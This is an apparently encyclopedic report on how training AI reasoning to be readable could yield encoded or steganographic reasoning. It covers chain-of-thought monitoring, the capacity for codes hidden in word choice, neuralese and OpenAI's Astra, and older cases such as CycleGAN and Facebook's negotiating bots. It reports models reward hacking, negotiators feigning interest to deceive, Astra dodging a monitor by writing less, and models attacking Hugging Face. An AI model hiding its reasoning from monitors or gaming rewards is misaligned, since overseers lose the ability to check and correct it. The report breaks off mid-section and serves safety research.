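# Encoded Reasoning and Private Languages in AI Models Trained to Be Readable

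## What readability pressure and encoded reasoning are

Encoded reasoning is reasoning that an AI language model does in text whose meaning human readers cannot see. Current models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers and safety researchers read those steps to learn what a model is about to do and why. Developers also shape the steps in training, often so that people can follow them. Readability pressure is any training signal that favours reasoning text that is clear or acceptable to people, or to a program that reads it for them. This pressure may keep the reasoning open to inspection, but it may also teach a model to write text that passes inspection while it does its actual reasoning in a code or a private language.

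### How models come to write their reasoning down

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To write, it reads all the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a network design with many layers of computation. Within one pass, information moves up through the layers but cannot go back down, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can take in sequence before it emits a token. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes how a model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result as a token, which the next pass reads at the first layer and builds on. Writing the token compresses a long list of internal numbers, which researchers can so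 far only partly interpret, into one item from a fixed vocabulary, which people can usually read.

A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before giving its answer. Users of earlier chatbots got one by adding an instruction such as "think step by step". Today's reasoning models write one because developers train them to, largely through reinforcement learning on final answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens of the high-scoring attempts more probable. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One was for a correct result, which a program checked by matching the answer or running the code. The other was for placing the reasoning between the prescribed markers, and neither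 depended on how the reasoning was worded.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect a model's working to be honest, which is that training doesn't judge the working directly. A chatbot's step-by-step answer has to meet the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness as the rest of its output, whereas training on final answers favors whatever working helps the model score well and penalizes nothing in it. Models write their working in ordinary language mainly because they first learn from human text and carry its habits into later training. Rewarding correct answers does little to reinforce those habits.

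### Why people want to read it

A monitor is a person, program or model that reads another model's reasoning to look for trouble. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, for reward hacking on coding tasks by reading its chain of thought. Reward hacking means collecting a high score through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. In December 2025, OpenAI made the same comparison on 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, and reading the reasoning worked better in almost every setting. One test of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, was a marked exception, with very low scores.

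OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, so it depends on the monitor as well as the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of the text alone. Legibility is how well a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning behind the output the text contains. A tidy explanation that omits the decisive step is legible but has poor coverage, and the reverse is true of a complete derivation in an unknown notation.

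The best-known statement of why readable reasoning matters for safety is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues reason that many of the gravest harms an AI system could do, such as sabotage or copying itself out of its developer's control, would probably take long planning. In a transformer, any sufficiently long series of steps must pass through the chain of thought, so a monitor that understood the text would have a chance to catch the plan before the model acted on it. They call the underlying condition the externalized reasoning property, meaning that on sufficiently difficult tasks the model must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that humans can understand it by default. The need for working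 memory follows from the architecture, but the readability is only an observation about models so far. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could give its tokens completely different meanings that nobody can decode, which would defeat most monitoring. Models will also need the chain of thought for fewer tasks as they become able to do more of their reasoning internally, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all.

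Schulz sketches a two-part safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would first show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without a chain of thought, and then that a monitor would notice if the model used its chain of thought to do it. If the model can reason in a code that the monitor misses, the second part fails even if the first is sound.

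The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". The brief also declines to recommend that companies publish the raw text, since an audience would give them a motive to sanitise it. The worry is that rewarding reasoning for how it looks makes it a less reliable guide to what the model does.

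### The kinds of readability pressure

Companies still apply such pressure, both deliberately and unintentionally. DeepSeek's case is the best documented. Its R1-Zero model reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and showed language mixing, or switching between human languages within one piece of reasoning. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) links the mixing to a base model trained on several languages, chiefly English and Chinese. DeepSeek began training the successor, R1, with supervised learning, teaching it to imitate thousands of clean chains of thought in a conversational, human-like style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these were R1-Zero's own reasoning after filtering and correction by human annotators. DeepSeek then added a reward for using one language. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) defines this reward as the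 proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. The reward is crude because it favours English words over Chinese ones in an English text regardless of what they mean.

Penalties for forbidden content act more directly on meaning. A developer may lower the reward whenever a monitor finds a banned word, an offensive remark or an intention to cheat. The monitor can be a simple string search or another language model that judges the whole text. Schulz lists several motives for using such a monitor, including better behaviour in training, text fit to show to users, and legal pressure to leave no incriminating reasoning on record.

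Length penalties fit the definition less well. They are usually meant to save computation, and a short text may be easier or harder to follow than a long one. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured their effect on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. A language model rated legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the two ratings. On a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps of training with a length penalty, and to 3.48 after 200. On a broader set of exam questions it fell less, from 3.96 to 3.87. These losses are modest and come from a short run. Anwar and colleagues treat them mainly as losses of coverage, because the compressed text leaves steps out. A fall in monitorability is therefore not enough to show that a model is encoding its reasoning.

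Training pressure on a model's final answer can also change its reasoning, even when rewards don't depend on the reasoning. Schulz reports two ways this feedback spillover happens. First, the answer usually resembles the reasoning before it, so penalising answers that mention cheating also makes reasoning that mentions cheating less common. Second, the same network weights produce both texts, so wording learned in one carries over to the other. Korbak and colleagues add that if human raters can see the chain of thought, their opinion of it affects their scores, which may later be used to train the automatic judge that assigns rewards. Developers who use a monitor only to find and fix faults in their training tasks also create a slow selection effect across successive models, because the faults that the monitor misses survive.

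Developers sometimes expose chains of thought to the reward function by accident, so a company's policy does not always reflect how much of the text can affect the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during work on Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

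Anwar and colleagues propose a different reward, which involves no judgement of style or content. The model receives it when a chain of thought makes the output that followed it easier to predict than the other chains of thought sampled for the same question do. With this reward alone, a model could raise its score by developing a private code that links certain phrases to certain outputs. The researchers therefore add a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given text, to discourage the model from giving old words new meanings.

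### One calculation in five forms

Suppose a model receives this question: "A café has six tables with four chairs each, and five of the chairs are broken. Varnishing a sound chair costs 3 euros. How much will it cost to varnish all the sound chairs?" There are 24 chairs, of which 19 are sound, so the answer is 57 euros. The five invented chains of thought below might each come before the answer "57 euros".

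| Form | What the model writes as its working |
|---|---|
| Plain English | Six tables with four chairs each make 24 chairs. Five are broken, so 19 are left. 19 times 3 is 57. |
| Mixed languages | Six tables mal vier, das sind 24 chairs. Fünf are broken, bleiben 19. 19 times drei is 57. |
| Private vocabulary | Lantern the tables, brindle. Husk, corvid. Lantern again, tansy. |
| Hidden inside innocent text | The café could use some colour by the door. Geraniums would do well there, and a bench might suit the quieter side. |
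| Not written | (nothing) |

Anyone who knows a little German can follow the second version, so language mixing by itself conceals very little. But it can be a symptom of language drift, in which a model's wording gradually moves away from ordinary usage during training. Drifted text might also be ungrammatical, or occasionally use "husk" to mean "subtract" in otherwise normal sentences. There is no sharp point at which drifted text becomes unreadable.

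The third version is well past any such point. "Lantern" stands for multiplication both times, "husk" for subtraction, and the remaining words for the three numbers. This is a private language because the words have stable meanings that differ from their ordinary ones, and the reasoning is encoded because a human reader cannot see those meanings. It is not disguised, though, so a monitor that cannot decode it can still flag the text as odd.

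In the fourth version, nothing in the text looks odd. Steganographic reasoning is encoded reasoning inside text that looks like ordinary work on something else. The remarks about geraniums would count as an example only if some incidental feature of them carried the 24 and the model read that value back from its own text to arrive at 19. If the model had already worked out 57 and only hid the number in a paragraph about flowers, that would be steganographic messaging, which hides a known piece of information and computes nothing in the hidden form. One defence researchers have proposed is a paraphraser, a separate model that rewords the text, keeping its apparent meaning, before anyone reads it or the first model uses it again.

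In the last version, a monitor can read only the answer. A model can do a sum this easy internally, within the passes that produce "57 euros". Latent reasoning, or neuralese, extends this to long problems by passing vectors of numbers from one stage of the reasoning to the next without turning them into words. Schulz describes two experimental designs. One feeds the network's final internal state straight back into its first layer, and the other runs the middle layers several times in a single pass. When he wrote in October 2025, both were fairly small demonstrations, and neither had been shown to scale to the performance of the best models.

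### Rival uses of the terms

The literature does not use the term "encoded reasoning" consistently. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) used it for any intermediate steps that a model writes in a way human readers cannot understand. Schulz later used it as an umbrella term for linguistic drift, steganography and "alien reasoning", which means thinking in concepts so foreign to people that no straightforward translation exists. A year later, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) narrowed it to illegible text that isn't disguised as innocent text.

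The meaning of "steganographic" has also shifted. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf et al., 2025) applies the word to models that replace penalised expressions with others, which Schulz and colleagues class as encoded but not steganographic reasoning. A report that training has produced "steganography" may therefore concern a handful of substitute words in otherwise plain reasoning, which is much easier than computing inside a paragraph about geraniums. From here on, this report uses "encoded reasoning" in the broad 2023 sense, whether or not the text looks innocent, and "steganographic reasoning" only for the disguised kind.

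### Load-bearing text

A strange chain of thought may be a code, or it may play no part in producing the answer. Reasoning text is load-bearing if the model needs it to reach its answer. Schulz makes the same distinction between reasoning as computation and reasoning as rationalisation, where the text may be an explanation added after the model has settled on its answer.

The usual test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. In the café example, an experimenter could replace 19 with 18 and let the model continue. An answer of 54 would show that the model used the written number. An answer of 57 would suggest that it got the result some other way, although it might also have noticed and corrected the error. Korbak and colleagues recommend this kind of check on a larger scale, and treat a low rate of changed answers as a possible sign that the reasoning is only for show.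 Schulz and colleagues apply it to hidden text by corrupting one encoded value and checking whether the error carries through to later steps. They also measure the model's accuracy when it must answer immediately, because a correct encoding proves little if the model could have solved the task without it.

Deleting the text is a less precise test and can mislead. Schulz cites experiments in which models did better on some problems after writing only meaningless filler tokens. Each extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another position at which to compute. A model may therefore lose accuracy when a stretch of gibberish is deleted, even though the gibberish has no meaning. Changing a single value in the text and checking for the wrong answer that the change should produce comes closer to showing that the reasoning depends on what the text says.

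## Why rewarding readable text could produce a private language

A model's internal state holds far more information than one token of written reasoning can express, so a model that packed more into each token could in principle reason better in the same amount of text. A readability reward limits how the extra information can look, but it has no effect on information that the judge (the person or program scoring the text) doesn't notice. It is much less settled whether training would find a code that the judge would miss.

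### How little a token carries

Information theory measures a message by the number of alternatives it rules out. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing among N of them takes log2 N bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 therefore carries at most about 16.6 bits. Text reaches that maximum only if every token is equally likely at every position, and ordinary prose is far more predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. That is 5 or 6 bits for an average word and its space, about a third of the maximum for a token.

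The model picks each token using an internal state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. A list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each is 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. Much of that information is probably redundant or irrelevant to the next step, so the ratio exaggerates how much a wider channel would help.

The model can still use some of the information it leaves out of the token, because a mechanism called attention gives a transformer access to the internal states it computed at earlier positions. But information only moves up through the layers, so a result from layer 80 can reach layer 1 at a later position only as a token. The bottleneck therefore matters most for long serial reasoning, which is also the kind that Korbak and colleagues hoped monitors could read.

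Training on final answers favours whatever raises the score, so it would favour denser text if that let a model carry more intermediate results from step to step. This doesn't require the model to conceal anything. The result would be a shorthand, which would become a private language once its words had stable meanings of their own.

### What a readability reward leaves free

Suppose the judge assigns every text exactly one apparent meaning. The information in the text then divides into two parts:

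H(text) = H(apparent meaning) + H(text | apparent meaning)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. H(text | apparent meaning) is the uncertainty about the exact wording that remains once the apparent meaning, which the judge can see, is known. A message that doesn't change the apparent meaning must be encoded in the choice of wording, so its average length cannot exceed H(text | apparent meaning).

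For example, if a chain of thought has five sentences and the model could word each in four ways that the judge treats as equivalent, there are 4^5 = 1,024 versions of the same text. Choosing among them conveys 10 bits if all are equally likely. Ten bits can encode any whole number from 0 to 1,023, which would be enough for the 57 euros in the café example but too few for a plan. With 2,000 such sentences, the model could encode 4,000 bits, about as much information as 700 words of ordinary English.

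The bound depends on the model's habits as well as on the number of options. If the model normally uses one of the four wordings 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, the entropy per sentence is 0.85 bits instead of 2. The model could start using all four equally often, but anyone who compared the new text with its usual prose might notice.

Many readability rewards have the form R = S − λP, where S is the task score, P is the judge's penalty for the text, and λ is the penalty's weight. The judge gives the same penalty to any two texts it can't tell apart. The table below gives invented values for five ways of doing one task, with λ set to 1.

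| What the model does | S | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons openly in plain text | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Carries the same reasoning in the wording of innocent text | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Works out the answer internally and writes a plausible explanation | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fits in extra working with an undisguised code | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fits in the same extra working behind innocent text | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

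Open reasoning, hidden reasoning and a made-up explanation all earn 0.8, so this reward does not favor open reasoning over the other two. The penalty removes undisguised code, which would otherwise have earned more than plain text, but the model that hides its extra working earns the most. A readability reward of this form eliminates visible kinds of encoding but leaves invisible kinds available to any model capable of them, even though it never rewards concealment itself.

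Some writers on AI safety argue that a private language can arise without the model adding anything to its text, because models pick up finer distinctions in text than people do. Most people get the same idea from two sentences that differ by a synonym, and see little difference between two lines of nonsense. A language model can have a different internal state for each of them, and its later steps can depend on the difference. On this view, encoded reasoning is a difference in what two readers get from the same text. A ten-bit message may convey anything from zero to ten bits depending on how the reader decodes it, and the model may recover more bits than the monitor does.

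The capacity bound applies only to information that the text carries from one step to the next, such as an intermediate result. It does not cover knowledge or goals stored in the network's weights, which are present at every step and take up no room in the text.

### How training might find a code

*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Ray, 2022) gives an early account of how a code could develop without any intention to deceive. Ray calls the free choices of wording, including synonyms, punctuation, word order and spelling, the "null space" of natural language. Ray imagines an experiment in which a model sees a useful hint only at the first step of a task. Developers sample many chains of thought, keep those that end in success, and train the model on them. They also apply a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model.

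At first, incidental features of the wording are unrelated to the hint. But in a large sample, some feature will appear alongside the hint by chance in the successful chains, and training on those chains strengthens the connection. Later steps can then come to rely on it. Ray expected the KL penalty to push such connections into the null space, where the penalty would not apply.

A commenter objected that the KL penalty applies there too. KL divergence compares the probabilities of tokens, not their meanings, so a model that always picks one of two phrases incurs a penalty even if the original model used both equally often. Ray agreed but replied that hiding information adds the least divergence where the original model was already uncertain. The example with four wordings supports both points. If the original model uses all four equally often, always choosing the one that the message requires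 adds log2 4 = 2 bits of divergence and conveys 2 bits. If the original model uses one wording 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, conveying the same 2 bits adds 3.3 bits of divergence on average. Ray added that this divergence would be hard to spot, because a model also moves away from its original probabilities when it gets better at the task.

The discussion then turned to whether the KL penalty favours openness. One reply argued that language models predict grammar more confidently than ideas, so changing what the text says may incur a smaller penalty than phrasing it oddly. Another commenter asked why a model would benefit from hiding a useful fact when it could just write it down. I find no answer to this in the bottleneck alone, because stating the fact openly works equally well unless something discourages it.

 

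A length limit would discourage a model from stating a fact plainly, and so would a penalty for stating it. Rewarding readable text matters to Ray's argument because it can create that penalty.

### The memo proposal

A short forum post from 2025 proposes widening the channel while keeping it in words, and adding a readability requirement and a paraphraser. It reports no experiment. Its author thought latent reasoning was probably the key to highly capable models and wanted an alternative that people could read.

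An earlier post, from April 2025, had suggested that a model could write many English tokens per pass while it reasons, then return to one at a time for its final answer and for tidy summaries of its reasoning. The writer, who disclosed having no formal training in computer science, had no method at first but later sketched one in the comments. A small model would read the large model's internal state and write the next five tokens. One pass of the large model could then influence six tokens, or about 100 bits at most.

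The memo proposal takes its words from the network's layers. It relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with related meanings near each other. For example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives numbers close to those for "queen". Simple embeddings need only 100 to 300 numbers per word, while the post assumes that a layer has tens of thousands of neurons, each holding one number.

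The procedure runs as follows:

1. The first 300 neurons of each layer form an embedding, and the layer emits the corresponding word.
2. The words from all the layers make up a memo, which has as many words as the network has layers.
3. Training pushes the memo to resemble a text on a subject similar to the problem.
4. A separate model paraphrases the memo, to remove euphemisms and any alien language.
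5. The main model reads the paraphrase, together with its chain of thought, at the next step.

A network with 100 layers would write a memo of 100 words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the memo could carry at most 100 × 16.6 = 1,660 bits, which is a hundred times the limit for one token but less than 3% of the 64,000-bit internal state. At Shannon's rate, 100 words of ordinary English carry only 500 to 600 bits, about a third of the memo's capacity. A memo that used all of its capacity would look like a random list of words.

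The proposal's training target only ties the memo to a subject, which is looser than requiring fluency and doesn't require accuracy. For a problem about triangles, any text about triangles would do, whether or not it described the model's work. The room for a code is then H(text | subject), so the code could use most of what the memo says as well as how it says it. Different statements about triangles could come to stand for different stages of the calculation. A paraphraser that kept the apparent meaning of each statement would also keep the differences between them.

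The author accepts that the model may develop a foreign language, and predicts that it will be "immune to the paraphraser" but easier to understand for people who can see the memos and their context. The immunity is plausible for a code in which whole statements carry private meanings, but it fits poorly with the decision to add a paraphraser to prevent alien language. The prediction about understanding assumes that people would have many memos and the problems behind them, and that the private meanings would stay the same from one memo to the next.

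The proposal also has practical gaps. Every memo would open with words from the first layers, produced before the later layers had computed anything. Ordinary training also relies on small continuous adjustments, but picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so developers would need a workaround. In a variant described in the post, many groups of neurons produce several parallel texts, which the model can consult and delete. This would raise the capacity further and give people more to check.

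The author argues that paraphrasing would take little compute, citing GPT-4o's estimate that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could reword a 100-token memo in about 5 billion arithmetic operations. The usual rule of two operations per parameter per token gives about 25 billion for the smallest GPT-2, which is still little compared with one pass of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But GPT-2 paraphrases poorly, and a reliable paraphraser would need more compute.

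### Efficiency, evasion and drift

A private language could arise because it is efficient, because it evades a penalty, or because nothing stops the wording from drifting. Rewarding readable text has a different effect in each case.

A model has the most reason to compress its reasoning when length is penalised or when the reasoning would not fit in the available space if written out plainly. The model would depend on the resulting code to reason but gain nothing by disguising it, so a judge could penalise it on sight. Rewarding readability therefore discourages this kind of code until the compressed text passes for ordinary writing. The efficiency gains may also be small and irregular. For example, a phrase might keep most of its usual meaning while also prompting the model to check the previous step.

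A model is rewarded for hiding its reasoning only if training penalizes what that reasoning says. Suppose a model scores 0.4 on a task through honest work and 0.9 through a forbidden shortcut, and a judge deducts 0.6 for any reasoning that mentions the shortcut. Honest work then earns 0.4, an openly planned shortcut 0.3, and a concealed one 0.9. If the shortcut takes little thought, the model can use it without mentioning it. The model needs a code only if it has to work the shortcut out in writing. In OpenAI's paper on monitoring o3-mini, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned against training that teaches models to obscure their reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid the chain of thought of its early reasoning model o1-preview from users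 mainly to protect it from supervision in the long term.

A model's wording can drift even when the changes neither earn reward nor avoid a penalty. If training scores only final answers, a model can write "husk" for "subtract" without lowering its score, as long as it keeps reading "husk" the same way. Small accidental changes like this can then accumulate. A reward for clear English directly counters the drift because it favors ordinary wording over these changes.

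*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists drift away from legible English and optimisation pressure as separate threats to readable reasoning. But the obvious remedy for drift, rewarding readable text, is itself a form of optimisation pressure. How much harm it does should depend on what the judge penalises. A model has a strong reason to hide particular thoughts if it is penalised for expressing them, but little reason to hide anything if it is only rewarded for using familiar words.

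### Reasons to doubt that a code would develop

A new code would have to replace the ways of using words that models learn from human text. Ordinary words already have meanings that the model can both write and read, while a new code has none until training creates them. A KL penalty adds to the advantage of ordinary words by reducing the reward for departures from the original model's wording.

Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Suppose a code works only if the model makes five wording choices correctly, with four options for each. A model choosing at random would get all five right once in 1,024 attempts. It would still gain nothing unless it also interpreted the combination correctly in its later steps. If that were equally unlikely, both would happen together about once in a million attempts.

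A code would be much more likely to develop if it could grow piece by piece. A single slightly informative choice of wording could help a little straight away, and training could build on it. The same network also writes and reads the chain of thought, so the ability to write the code and the ability to read it do not have to develop in separate models. One participant in the discussion of Ray's post proposed removing this advantage by training several models separately and making them respond to each other's reasoning. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether useful codes can start small. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, guesses that Astra could not jump straight to steganographic reasoning but could learn it given a gradual path and enough selection pressure.

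Strange text may also serve no purpose. A reward for correct answers does not penalise unnecessary words, so training can reinforce them just because they appeared in successful attempts. Researchers still disagree about how much of the odd vocabulary in deployed models is useless.

The evidence from Astra partly supports the sceptics. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Yet OpenAI saw no evidence of steganographic reasoning, so better control over wording has evidently not been enough to produce a detectable code, although a well-disguised one might go undetected.

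### Latent reasoning and the Astra debate

A model could also escape the bottleneck by no longer reasoning through text. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes chain of thought as a loop through written language. Latent reasoning keeps the loop but feeds the model's internal numbers back in instead of words. With a state of 4,000 numbers, the most information each step can carry rises from 16.6 bits to 64,000 bits, and there is no text for anyone to read, reward or paraphrase. The memo was meant to get part of this gain while still using words.

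Latent reasoning makes training less efficient. When a model learns from existing text, it can predict every token at once, because all the preceding tokens are already known. If each step also needs the internal vector from the step before, the steps have to run one after another. Forecasters suggested in 2025 that the leading companies had apparently not adopted the method because it made training less efficient and improved performance only slightly.

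On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. With this technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, the network processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used it in part of Astra's architecture. Recurrent depth can reduce the computing power each prompt requires.

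The first reactions were severe. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the 2023 paper on hidden reasoning, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct the attack.

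Pachocki answered within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means the number of operations the model must perform in sequence before it writes a token. A 100-layer network could take 200 sequential steps before each token if it ran every layer twice, or 100,000 if a latent loop ran the whole network 1,000 times. By Pachocki's figure, Astra is much closer to a somewhat deeper ordinary transformer than to a model that reasons in neuralese.

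Some critics revised their views accordingly. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, had called the report very bad if true, but later described the change as only a minor increase in hidden serial computation. The remaining worry, which several experts raised with Kahn, was mostly that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Korbak, then at OpenAI, said he would love the leading companies to commit never to train a recurrent model at the frontier, and maintained that Astra was not recurrent. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had a particular stake in the matter because he had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

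OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its researchers attribute the decline to factors other than architecture. Pachocki says models have become better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing any out. He also says they now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the separation meant to shield the reasoning from training pressure. If he is right, some pressure to make the reasoning readable is returning indirectly.

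*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general progress doesn't explain the whole decline. In OpenAI's tests of whether a model can follow instructions about how to word its reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The commentary treats the size of the overall change as a sign that something else contributed, possibly recurrent depth or accidental training pressure on the chain of thought. Comparing two models that differ only in recurrent depth could isolate its effect.

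When Astra knew that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it sometimes avoided detection by writing less. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning on tasks that required written working. A model that can do more within each forward pass has less need to pack information into words, so efficiency gives it less reason to develop a private language. It still has a reason to evade penalties, but on a growing range of tasks it can do so by leaving the incriminating steps unwritten.

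## Hidden signals and language drift in earlier systems

Training has already produced a code that the system judging the output did not detect, though in an image translator rather than a language model. CycleGAN, introduced in 2017, translates between two kinds of image using a pair of networks trained together. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and the other turned maps back into photographs.

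### A photograph inside a map

The training signal had two parts. A discriminator, a separate network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, penalised maps that did not look real. The cyclic consistency loss penalised differences between the original photograph and the rebuilt one. If F is the network that draws maps, G is the one that rebuilds photographs and x is a photograph, this loss is ||G(F(x)) − x||. A matching loss applied to maps passed through G and then F. The training was meant to make F keep the photograph's content in the visible features of the map.

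A map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many different photographs fit the same map, yet the second network had to restore these details. The combined training signal therefore resembles a readability reward of the form S − λP, with the quality of the rebuilt photograph as the task score and the discriminator as the judge of appearance.

Chu and colleagues noticed the result in a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the rebuilt photograph had the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other sets of images. When they amplified the local contrast of a generated map, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank.

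They then damaged the maps to find out what information the second network was using. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to see, degraded the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother disturbances, which would alter the map a person sees, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint signal rather than the visible map.

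An image has far more room for such a signal than a page of prose. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values, so one hidden bit in each would give nearly 50 times the 4,000 bits that 2,000 sentences could carry in the earlier example. Training can also build up the signal gradually, by calculating how a tiny change in each pixel affects the rebuilt photograph and strengthening the changes that help. Chu and colleagues found that the second network became steadily more sensitive during training, so smaller and smaller alterations to a map could make it produce a chosen photograph. Reinforcement learning on text cannot build up a signal as directly, because it cannot adjust a word by a tiny amount.

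Chu and colleagues planned to test adding a fourth image channel to hold the extra information, so that it need not be hidden in the map. They also suggested that blocking the hidden signal might force the networks to learn more meaningful correspondences. Other researchers have used CycleGAN to hide images on purpose, in a scheme described in the survey *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019).

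### The negotiators that left English

A constraint on how CycleGAN's images looked led it to encode information where people couldn't see it. The best-known early case in language had the opposite cause. No reward favoured ordinary wording, so the wording drifted visibly.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built agents at Facebook that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and the two had to agree on a division by exchanging messages. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for the points they won. When the researchers updated both agents this way, the messages diverged from human language.

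As a remedy, they trained only one agent and kept its partner fixed as an imitator of people, so the learner had to use messages the imitator could handle. They also added one round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points against the imitator's 4.2, while its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how poorly a model predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that even this small change might reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. The gain did not extend to people, who more often walked away from the tougher agent without a deal.

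Some of the agents trained or programmed to pursue points also learned to pretend to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later concede it. They did this in fluent English, so a reward for ordinary wording would not have penalized it.

Facebook's researchers changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the work continued. Kahn (2026) explains this in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, which corrects press accounts with the help of Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the 2017 paper. The *Telegraph* had run the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and other reports had suggested that the company acted out of fear. Kahn quotes an example of the bots' shorthand, "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the speaker would take three items and leave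 the rest.

Kahn describes the shorthand as an efficient way for bots to negotiate. The paper contains no such transcript and does not measure how much the altered messages conveyed, so it is weak evidence that the agents had found a better code. They may have stopped writing English only because they were not rewarded for it.

Agents that never learn a human language can develop a working code. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents from scratch on a question-and-answer game about objects. The pairs reached nearly perfect accuracy, but their languages were neither interpretable nor compositional, meaning they did not build descriptions from separate parts for shape and colour. With a large enough vocabulary, one agent ignored the other's questions and gave every object its own symbol.

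### Holding a relay of translators to English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a task that let them measure drift exactly. One agent translated a French sentence into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both agents were first trained on ordinary translation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the first agent according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence, while the second learned from the correct German directly. Neither agent was scored on the English itself in this stage.

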